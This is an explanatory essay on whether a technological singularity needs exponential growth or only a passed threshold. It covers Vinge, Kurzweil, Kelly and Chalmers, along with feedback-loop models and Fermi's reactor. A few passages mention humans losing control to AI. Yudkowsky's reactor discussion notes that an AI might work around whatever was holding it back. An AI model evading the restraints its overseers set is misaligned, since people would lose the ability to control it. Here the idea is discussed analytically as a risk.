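# Whether a technological singularity requires exponential progress, and whether humans could still opt out

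## What "singularity", "threshold" and "opting out" mean

A technological singularity is a supposed transition after which human affairs no longer follow their old pattern. Most writers tie it to the arrival of intelligence greater than human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks of people and machines, or in altered human brains. Some hold that such a transition needs exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Others hold that slower progress would be enough if it carried some quantity past a threshold, a level at which the consequences change sharply even if the quantity itself changes smoothly. Writers also disagree about whether a person, a country or humanity as a whole could still opt out. In both disputes, people often misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different events.

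### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary written the year after the mathematician's death, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how ever faster technological progress and the changes it was making to daily life seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life as people knew it could not go on. The remark is a single sentence in a long tribute, and it does not mention thinking machines. Ulam did not date the conversation or give a mechanism for the singularity. He also did not specify exponential growth, and progress can accelerate without being exponential, just as a falling stone speeds up but the distance it covers does not grow exponentially.

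In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) singled out one event, the building of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

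Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

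The essay that spread the idea, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), came ten years later and was written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He differed here from von Neumann, who seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. The superhuman mind might be a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a person working through a very close interface with a computer, or a biologically improved human. Vinge said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The essay calls what follows "an exponential runaway", but its definition depends on what kind of mind is driving progress and would apply to a growth curve of any shape.

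The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity in terms of exponential growth. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described it as a future period, not an instant, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He called it "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". He quoted von Neumann's remark as support and took it to mean that human progress is exponential, which goes beyond Ulam's sentence reporting the remark.

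Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, but he placed the singularity in the 2040s. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expected the computing capacity added each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. So even Kurzweil's date is set by a threshold, the point on the exponential curve where the expansion seemed large enough to count as a singularity.

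### Three schools, and a change of phase

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was annoyed that people mixed these ideas together. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can therefore date new technologies fairly precisely. Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, whose core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong version adds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could foresee a smarter mind's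 choices would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

The third school is the intelligence explosion, in which Yudkowsky lists Good and himself. If technology can produce minds that are better at improving minds, it creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives. That average is the loop's multiplication factor. A burst of improvements dies out if the factor is below the critical point of 1 and sustains itself if the factor is above it. Yudkowsky adds that the ascent need not follow "a smooth exponential pathway", which makes this the school most at odds with the idea that a singularity is the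 end of an exponential curve.

In Yudkowsky's view, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which holds that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress would depart from the old trend as soon as fast machines took over the research from slow human brains. Yudkowsky does not explain how these last two claims contradict each other, but if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict a rapid ascent to superintelligence either. Someone who holds only the core claims avoids these contradictions but can offer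 neither a date nor a growth curve.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* also lists "phase transition" among the word's meanings, meaning a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthuman or artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. The term comes from physics, where a steady flame warms a pan of water gradually until it abruptly boils at 100 °C. Using the word "singularity" this way does not imply any particular speed of progress before the shift.

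### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant. At 7 percent a year, a quantity doubles about every ten years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next takes 5, then 2.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years, so the quantity in the model reaches infinity on a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and call such growth singular. Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth, is steepest halfway up, and then flattens towards a ceiling, forming an S-curve.

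Here are four quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,024 | – | just under 10 |

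The curves differ by at most 0.2 during the first decade, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart given ordinary measurement error. Nine years later, the hyperbolic quantity is more than five times the exponential one. By year 100, the logistic quantity has fallen below the linear one.

Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case of super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Milder cases, such as Kurzweil's "double exponential", where the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, never reach infinity. Kurzweil says that, mathematically, the singularity involves no discontinuity. Sandberg complains that the name "singularity" has nonetheless led people to suppose that a technological singularity must contain a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

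### Three events that share the name of threshold

By the summer of 2026, some heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July. Elon Musk said much the same, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also said it had begun, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), on the grounds that AI was starting to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) had already disagreed with Altman, because AI could not yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter.

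Clark's grounds concern a level of ability. The Sydney answer concerns a feedback loop. The two could both be right about the facts and still disagree about the word. (The facts were in dispute as well: Axios reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI.)

Kurzweil's parable about exponential growth also separates the different events that get called a threshold. A lake owner stays at home to keep lily pads, which double every few days, from covering the water and killing the fish. For months there are only tiny patches. When the pads still cover less than 1 percent of the lake, the owner takes the family on holiday. A few weeks later, the pads have doubled seven times, a 128-fold increase, and cover the whole lake.

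The fish die when cover reaches a certain level. The feedback loop became self-sustaining long before that, when each pad began to produce more than one successor. The point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, was the day the family drove off, although the lake looked no different then. If they had stayed, they could still have changed the outcome by clearing the pads at half cover, even though the loop was already self-sustaining. If the pads had spread by one fixed patch a week, full cover would still have killed the fish.

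With machines, too, each of these can happen alone. Deep Blue passed the level of the human world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it did not go on to design a better chess computer, and people did not lose control of it. Machines' general ability could pass the human level just as uneventfully. In a model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year, eventually passing the human level without any acceleration.

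A loop can also sustain itself without a superhuman mind in it. For example, more people meant more inventors, whose better technology let the land feed more people. Sandberg describes the economist Michael Kremer's model of this loop, in which population reaches infinity on a finite date. He notes that several authors found that a hyperbolic curve fit world population well until about 1970, when the real figures departed from it. AI systems that were good at AI research but poor at most other things might also sustain a loop. Passing the critical point does not by itself end control, either. A nuclear reactor has to reach that point to run, and operators then hold it there for years.

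Finally, humans could lose control before there is any runaway progress or superhuman machine. A society might hand its power grid, payments and air defences to software no cleverer than the staff it replaced, and come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do more damage than any government could accept. People might be able to date that point of no return only in hindsight, if at all.

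### Who opts out, and of what

Opting out can mean declining a technology or escaping its consequences, and at every scale the first does not guarantee the second. A person can refuse a brain implant or never consult a chatbot. Vinge imagines such people, the "stay-behinds", living on unaltered among superhuman minds, and hopes at most that they will be treated kindly. Even though they have refused the technology completely, their fate depends on those who adopted it.

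A community or a state can go further and forbid a technology within its borders by law or custom, but it still has to live beside neighbours who allow it. Vinge thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban merely ensures that someone else develops it first.

Only humanity as a whole could keep the technology from existing anywhere. When people decide to do this because they judge the technology too dangerous, it is called relinquishment. Vinge doubted this too, and expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it.

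Freedom to opt out at one of these levels does not guarantee it at another. A worldwide ban would apply even to a person who wanted the implant. After a point of no return, humanity by definition has no say over the outcome, but a person might still be free to live without the machines if whoever or whatever then held power allowed it. Good opened his 1965 paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If he was right, declining to build one would itself put humanity at risk.

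## The view that exponential growth brings the singularity

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the fullest case for treating the singularity as the end of an exponential curve. It argues that technology continues biological evolution, and that both speed up because each stage provides better tools for creating the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers bring faster improvement. As computers become better value, people also spend more on developing them, which raises the growth rate.

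The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W increases at a rate proportional to W itself, which is exponential growth. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by V, the result is a double exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints is milder than the one his equations imply, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

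As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, just as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food and space. But he argues that when one method stalls, engineers switch to another, and the overall trend continues. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when Moore's law ended, which he predicted would happen by 2019. These four transitions are good evidence that the trend can continue after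 a technology reaches its limits, but they do not guarantee a fifth. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that the overall trend will flatten too.

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the behaviour of the whole. Likewise, he claims to predict the overall course of technology but not which company or design will win. The comparison makes his law seem better founded than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the way molecules move and collide, whereas Kurzweil's model assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power.

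### From a growth rate to a date

Predicting a singularity from an exponential trend requires choosing a target level. The predicted wait is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the present level and the target.

Kurzweil's first milestone was computing power equal to the human brain's. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. By 2005 he had halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ and moved the date up to 2020.

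Nobody knew how much computing power would match the brain's, and Kurzweil mentions estimates a hundred times lower than his own. But if computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. If it had grown by a fixed amount each year, the same error would have changed the wait by a factor of about a hundred. Exponential growth matters to the argument mainly because it lets Kurzweil name a date to within a decade or so while knowing the target only very roughly. The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. If computing power doubles every two years instead of every year, every wait is twice as long.

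Kurzweil acknowledged that fast hardware is not enough for intelligence, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling roughly every year, so he thought scientists would have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts objects that he never put software progress on the same timeline as hardware progress, so it is unclear why the two should be ready together.

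The second target was Kurzweil's expectation that computers would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains by 2045. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, he expected that in the early 2030s each year's new computers would be between one and a thousand times as powerful as all human brains. Reaching a billion from there takes 20 to 30 doublings, which would have to happen within about fifteen years at most. At one doubling a year, computers would reach the target in the 2050s or early 2060s, so the 2045 date depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

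AI Impacts also questions the choice of a billionfold level, which does not correspond to any feature of the growth curve. If machines match all of humanity in the early 2030s, that would already seem to be a profound disruption. The billionfold level makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should have happened.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, but the description of what happens in 2045 has changed. In the publisher's summary, it is when people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

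### The missing knee

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) sometimes wrote as if the exponential curve had a special point. He said that technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and that growth turns explosive soon afterwards. One of the book's charts marks the knee.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked this idea in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium. He pointed out that an exponential curve is equally explosive at every point. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any year it is about a thousand times what it was ten years earlier.

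The knee in an exponential curve comes from the way people draw the chart. They usually set the vertical axis so that the highest value just fits. A quantity that doubles every year then stays in the bottom twentieth of the chart until a little over four years before the end, when it seems to take off. The take-off comes in about 1981 on a chart that ends in 1985, about 2001 on one that ends in 2005, and about 2041 on one that ends in 2045. The growth is the same in all three, but the vertical axis of each later chart covers a larger range, which makes the earlier take-off look flat.

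An exponential curve has a characteristic doubling time but no characteristic date, because moving along the curve has the same effect as rescaling it. For a quantity that doubles every year, 2ᵗ⁺¹⁰ = 1,024 × 2ᵗ, so the curve from ten years later is the old curve with every value multiplied by 1,024. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by ten, the curve becomes a straight line and the knee disappears.

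The Technium also reproduces a series of drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, progress turns vertical in 30 years. Winston then extends the curve by ten years, and the stretch that looked vertical now looks horizontal, with a new vertical stretch at the end. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that appears whenever people look back along an exponential, and that it "has always been near, and will always be near".

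### A chart that always points to now

Kelly also criticised "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's book. It plots how many years ago each of a series of milestones occurred against how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line, from the two-billion-year gap after the origin of life to the fourteen-year gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

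The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's trend line stopped about 30 years before his book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. He did not reject the general thesis, and said he already thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines.

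Drum's absurd result follows from the way the chart measures time. After both the origin of life and the personal computer, the gap to the next milestone was roughly half the time from that event to the present. If this ratio always holds, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before today. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at year zero on the chart, which is today only because the chart counts years back from today.

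Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for anyone alive in 1800. The arithmetic largely supports Kelly. Counting back from 1800 instead of 2005 changes the age of a 10,000-year-old milestone by about 2 percent, and the age of older ones by less, which is too small to see on a scale that runs from decades to billions of years. Only the last few milestones could show that the line pointed to a different date, and those are the hardest to choose fairly because recent events seem especially important.

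Kurzweil tried to answer the charge that he chose events selectively by combining fifteen lists of key events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They showed the same acceleration. This makes it unlikely that he picked events to suit his theory, but it does not remove the bias towards recent events, since all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same time.

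Kurzweil told Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log chart this way. The horizontal axis runs through 100 years ago, 10 years ago and 1 year ago without reaching the present, so it cannot continue into the future. A forecaster needs a linear time axis and must also show that the trend will not run into a limit. He said he drew the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

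Kurzweil is right about this, and Kelly also made a technical mistake. The Technium describes exponential growth as a straight line on a log-log chart, but it is straight only when the time axis is linear. The correction does not help Kurzweil much, because it means that his straight line does not show exponential growth either. He says that the gaps between major innovations are now halving every decade. If they had always done so, the two-billion-year gap would have occurred around 1700. Kurzweil can reply that acceleration itself was slower in the distant past, but then the chart does not support a constant doubling time or give a date for a singularity.

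### Where the reply puts the threshold

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, published in May 2006, Kurzweil (2006) conceded Kelly's main mathematical point. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said that he had never meant a point of infinite growth, and that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing. This was consistent with his book, which had already said that growth rates would remain finite.

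But he insisted that smooth growth can still be explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". His example was the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the internet. When it doubled each year from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, it doubled each year from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second transformed daily life.

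The growth curve of a savings account that earns 5 percent a year has no knee, but one day the account contains enough to buy a house, though nobody could tell which day from the curve alone. This example is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the singularity is meaningless.

It also implies that no point on an exponential curve is special in itself. Ten million nodes mattered more than ten thousand because of facts about people, such as how many friends, customers and colleagues they could reach online. If the network had added 10,000 nodes every year, it would have needed about a thousand years to grow from ten thousand to ten million. That enormous practical difference explains why Kurzweil cares so much about growth rates, but the network would still have reached ten million. Exponential growth brought forward the date when the network crossed the threshold, which depended on the consequences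 of having that many computers connected.

Another part of the exchange supports the same conclusion. Kelly had doubted that humans are clever enough to start the process, since a chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but still cannot build a mind smarter than its own. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees are just below a threshold. A few small genetic changes gave humans a larger cortex and a more useful thumb, which let them create technology and begin to model their own brains. On this account, the process depends on reaching a certain level of ability, which our ancestors could have reached at any speed.

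Kelly also thought that people could not perceive such a transition while they were inside it. He seems to have later decided that the transition does not depend on exponential growth. After he republished his essay in early 2026, a reader commented that phase transitions do not depend on the rate of change. Kelly apparently replied to agree, admitting that he had conflated the transition with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to cause it. He added that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity.

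## The view that passing a critical point is enough

Kelly came to accept a transition that could happen at any rate of change, similar to the one Vinge had described in 1993. Vinge defined the transition by the arrival of a superhuman mind and used the growth of computing power mainly to estimate the date. Three of his four routes to such a mind depended largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily enough over decades that he felt able to make a forecast.

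Vinge did not think the trend guaranteed a singularity. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, engineers might never automate the increasingly complex work of computer design. Hardware progress would then level off, and nothing would ever "wake up". He expected such a world to look like a golden age, with very powerful machines but no further progress. In this scenario, the exponential trend ends because machines never become good enough at design, so the trend and the threshold depend on each other.

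Software could also lag behind hardware. Vinge thought writing it would probably involve many false starts, in which case the first superhuman mind would appear well after hardware had overtaken the brain. It might then surprise even its makers. He imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He thought the closest comparison to a technological singularity was perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals. He left open how long the transition, or take-off, would last. A soft take-off would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard take-off might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

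### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no growth rate either. It supports one step beyond the first ultraintelligent machine, because that machine could design a better one than people can. It does not show that each later machine will improve on the last by enough to keep the sequence going.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, tried to fill this gap by splitting the argument into three premises. These are that there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human, that machines more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that these will soon lead to superintelligence. Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades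 for each of the others. All three premises assume that nothing, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, prevents intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on people finding a method they can easily improve. Programming is one, since programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Human reproduction doesn't qualify, because having better sex does not make the children more intelligent.

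The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer, though such a number may not mean anything. This is true whether a generation takes one day or two years, although 49 two-year generations would take about a century.

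The thesis might fail because each gain in intelligence could be smaller than the last. If the gains were 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and kept halving, even an endless series of machines would never get more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original designer. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing's abilities were not so far from an average person's, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This example supports the thesis only weakly, because Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

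The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to measures that fit the ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

An intelligence explosion, as Chalmers describes it, does not require progress to follow a particular curve over time. He distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones at ever shorter intervals, and says that either could happen without the other. He uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion alone, whether or not any quantity grows towards infinity. He also allows that a system much less intelligent than people overall could start the process if it were good enough at improving systems like itself.

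### Three paths to the same level

Suppose a machine's ability starts at 1 and human affairs change drastically when it reaches 100. Here are three ways it could get there, where *t* is the number of years since the start.

| Year | Adding 3 a year | Doubling every 5 years | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − *t*/33.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 61 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 91 | 64 | 9.6 |
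| 33 | 100 | 97 | 67 |
| Reaches 100 in year | 33.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |

All three paths reach 100 within three months of one another. If the consequences depend only on whether ability has reached 100, they begin at practically the same time on each path and do not require exponential growth.

The dates coincide only because the steady path starts so much faster. The exponential path adds just 0.15 in its first year, and steady progress at that pace would take more than 650 years to reach 100. The growth rate may also affect whether the event happens, since something could halt progress during those 650 years. Progress that flattens out at 90 never reaches the threshold, however fast it was at first.

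Vinge's 2005 slides contain a half-joking law that would produce steady progress of this kind. Under this law, the effectiveness of software increases only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubled every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount every two years. Vinge listed this as one way the singularity might fail to happen, and one symptom would be demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law. But if people kept buying faster hardware anyway, these fixed improvements would eventually bring software to any given level.

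### How steady change can have an abrupt effect

The drastic change at 100 in the table is only an assumption. A feedback loop can explain why a small change would have such a large effect.

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared minds to piles of uranium, in which each neutron may release others. Most human minds seemed to him "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one prompts, on average, less than one new idea. A fairly small proportion seemed supercritical, able to turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

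The difference is easy to calculate. Let *k* be the multiplication factor. One initial improvement leads on average to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total, including the first, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.90, 20 when *k* is 0.95, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

Suppose that *k* starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 every year, perhaps because software takes over a little more of the research. The number of improvements that eventually follow from each new idea doubles from 10 to 20 after five years, reaches 100 after nine, and becomes unlimited after ten, even though *k* rises at a constant rate.

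Chalmers's examples fit the same formula if each improvement is counted by its percentage gain. When every machine brings another 10 percent, *k* is 1 and the total has no limit. When the gains start at 10 percent and halve each time, *k* is 0.5 and the total is twice the first gain, which is 20 percent, or 21 percent with compounding.

In this view, exponential growth is a result of passing the critical point and is not needed to reach it. If *k* stays at 1.1, for example, and every round takes the same time, the number of improvements per round grows by 10 percent each round.

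### The Chicago reactor

Enrico Fermi's team passed a critical point of this kind on 2 December 1942, when they started the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses this example to introduce the problem of self-improving AI.

The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi had calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, so as the team added layer 57, they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then pulled one rod out, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and settled at a new value. Stray neutrons were starting new chain reactions, but each chain died out, which kept the level in proportion to 1/(1 − *k*). At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. The level doubled every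 two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, which works out to about a 16,000-fold increase.

The multiplication factor was only 1.0006, and the growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons happen to come late, from the decay of fragments left by the split atoms. Without these, the factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could not grow until the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second and risen about a millionfold in two seconds. The speed of growth therefore depends as much on the generation time, which is how long each trip around the loop takes, as on how far the factor exceeds 1.

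Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. Fermi knew enough about neutrons to predict which pull of the control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to make such a prediction about AI. An AI might also work around whatever was holding it back, whereas the bricks in Fermi's reactor could not push the control rod back out.

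Yudkowsky then describes what AI might do at different values of the factor. If it is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which cleverer machines achieve little more than their predecessors and life goes on much as before. If it is well above 1 and the AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories, there is an intelligence explosion. If it is only slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up a world economy that has already been growing roughly exponentially for decades, and people have some chance to react.

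The combustion case is a problem for the view that passing the critical point is enough. By Yudkowsky's loose comparison, the world economy has been slightly above its own critical point for decades, and few people would call that a singularity. Passing the critical point keeps progress going without outside help, but a sharp break in human affairs also requires a factor well above 1, a short generation time, or growth that continues until it reaches some further threshold.

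### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known evidence that intelligence itself has such thresholds comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares present it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no special engineering module that would explain why they can reach the moon and chimpanzees cannot. The main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains reached that size in small steps, and an enormous gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky adds that these steps do not seem to have become much harder as brains improved. *Homo sapiens* did not take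 ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not know which change was decisive. It might have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to become good enough before they worked together, so they cannot say how far AI is from a similar threshold. Another three- or fourfold increase in size might be enough, or AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research.

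Size alone looks like a poor guide to whether a system has passed the critical point. OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. This is like repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human at least five times in a row. The models became much more capable, but none of these increases set off a runaway.

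Human history also suggests that the effects of crossing such a threshold can be very slow. People had brains much like ours for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and almost all the growth in human power came after that, as people accumulated knowledge. The whole process was quick for evolution, but it would be an extremely soft take-off by Vinge's definition.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees also grew wide because chimpanzees could not catch up. Yudkowsky points out that human genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool, whereas knowledge crosses national borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. One AI could pull ahead of the others as humans did only if its developers kept their methods secret or other systems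 could not use them.

### Whether people are clever enough to start

A feedback loop above the human level can start only if people can reach that level. In an essay on The Technium, Kelly divides minds into three types. A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot make even its own equal. A Type 2 mind can make an equal but nothing substantially smarter. A Type 3 mind can make one smart enough to create something smarter still. People who predict a singularity assume that human minds are Type 3, but Kelly says this "remains an assumption".

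Chalmers calls this possibility a "failure of takeoff". He replies that people already seem to be at the take-off point for some abilities, such as programming, and that they could probably learn to simulate a brain and then improve on it. His argument from evolution is more persuasive. Natural selection has no intelligence, but it produced human minds, so a maker does not have to be more intelligent than what it makes.

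Kelly could answer that evolution needed billions of years, and he suggests that greater intelligence may have to evolve slowly. But that would rule out only a fast singularity, because humanity could still reach Vinge's threshold if slow evolution can produce a superhuman mind.

Kelly's types also treat the ability to build minds as a fixed property of a brain. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they could not have built a pocket calculator. Writing, mathematics, large research teams and computers have since changed what human minds can make, so a species could move from Type 1 to Type 3 without any increase in innate intelligence. Kelly is right that nobody could prove in advance that this would happen, and the same uncertainty applies to every later generation of machines.

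### Whether slightly worse machines come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that AI would transform the world but argued that the change would be spread out over time. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any AI is easier to build, so someone will build it first. That version would have almost as large an impact, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that earlier ones had already transformed.

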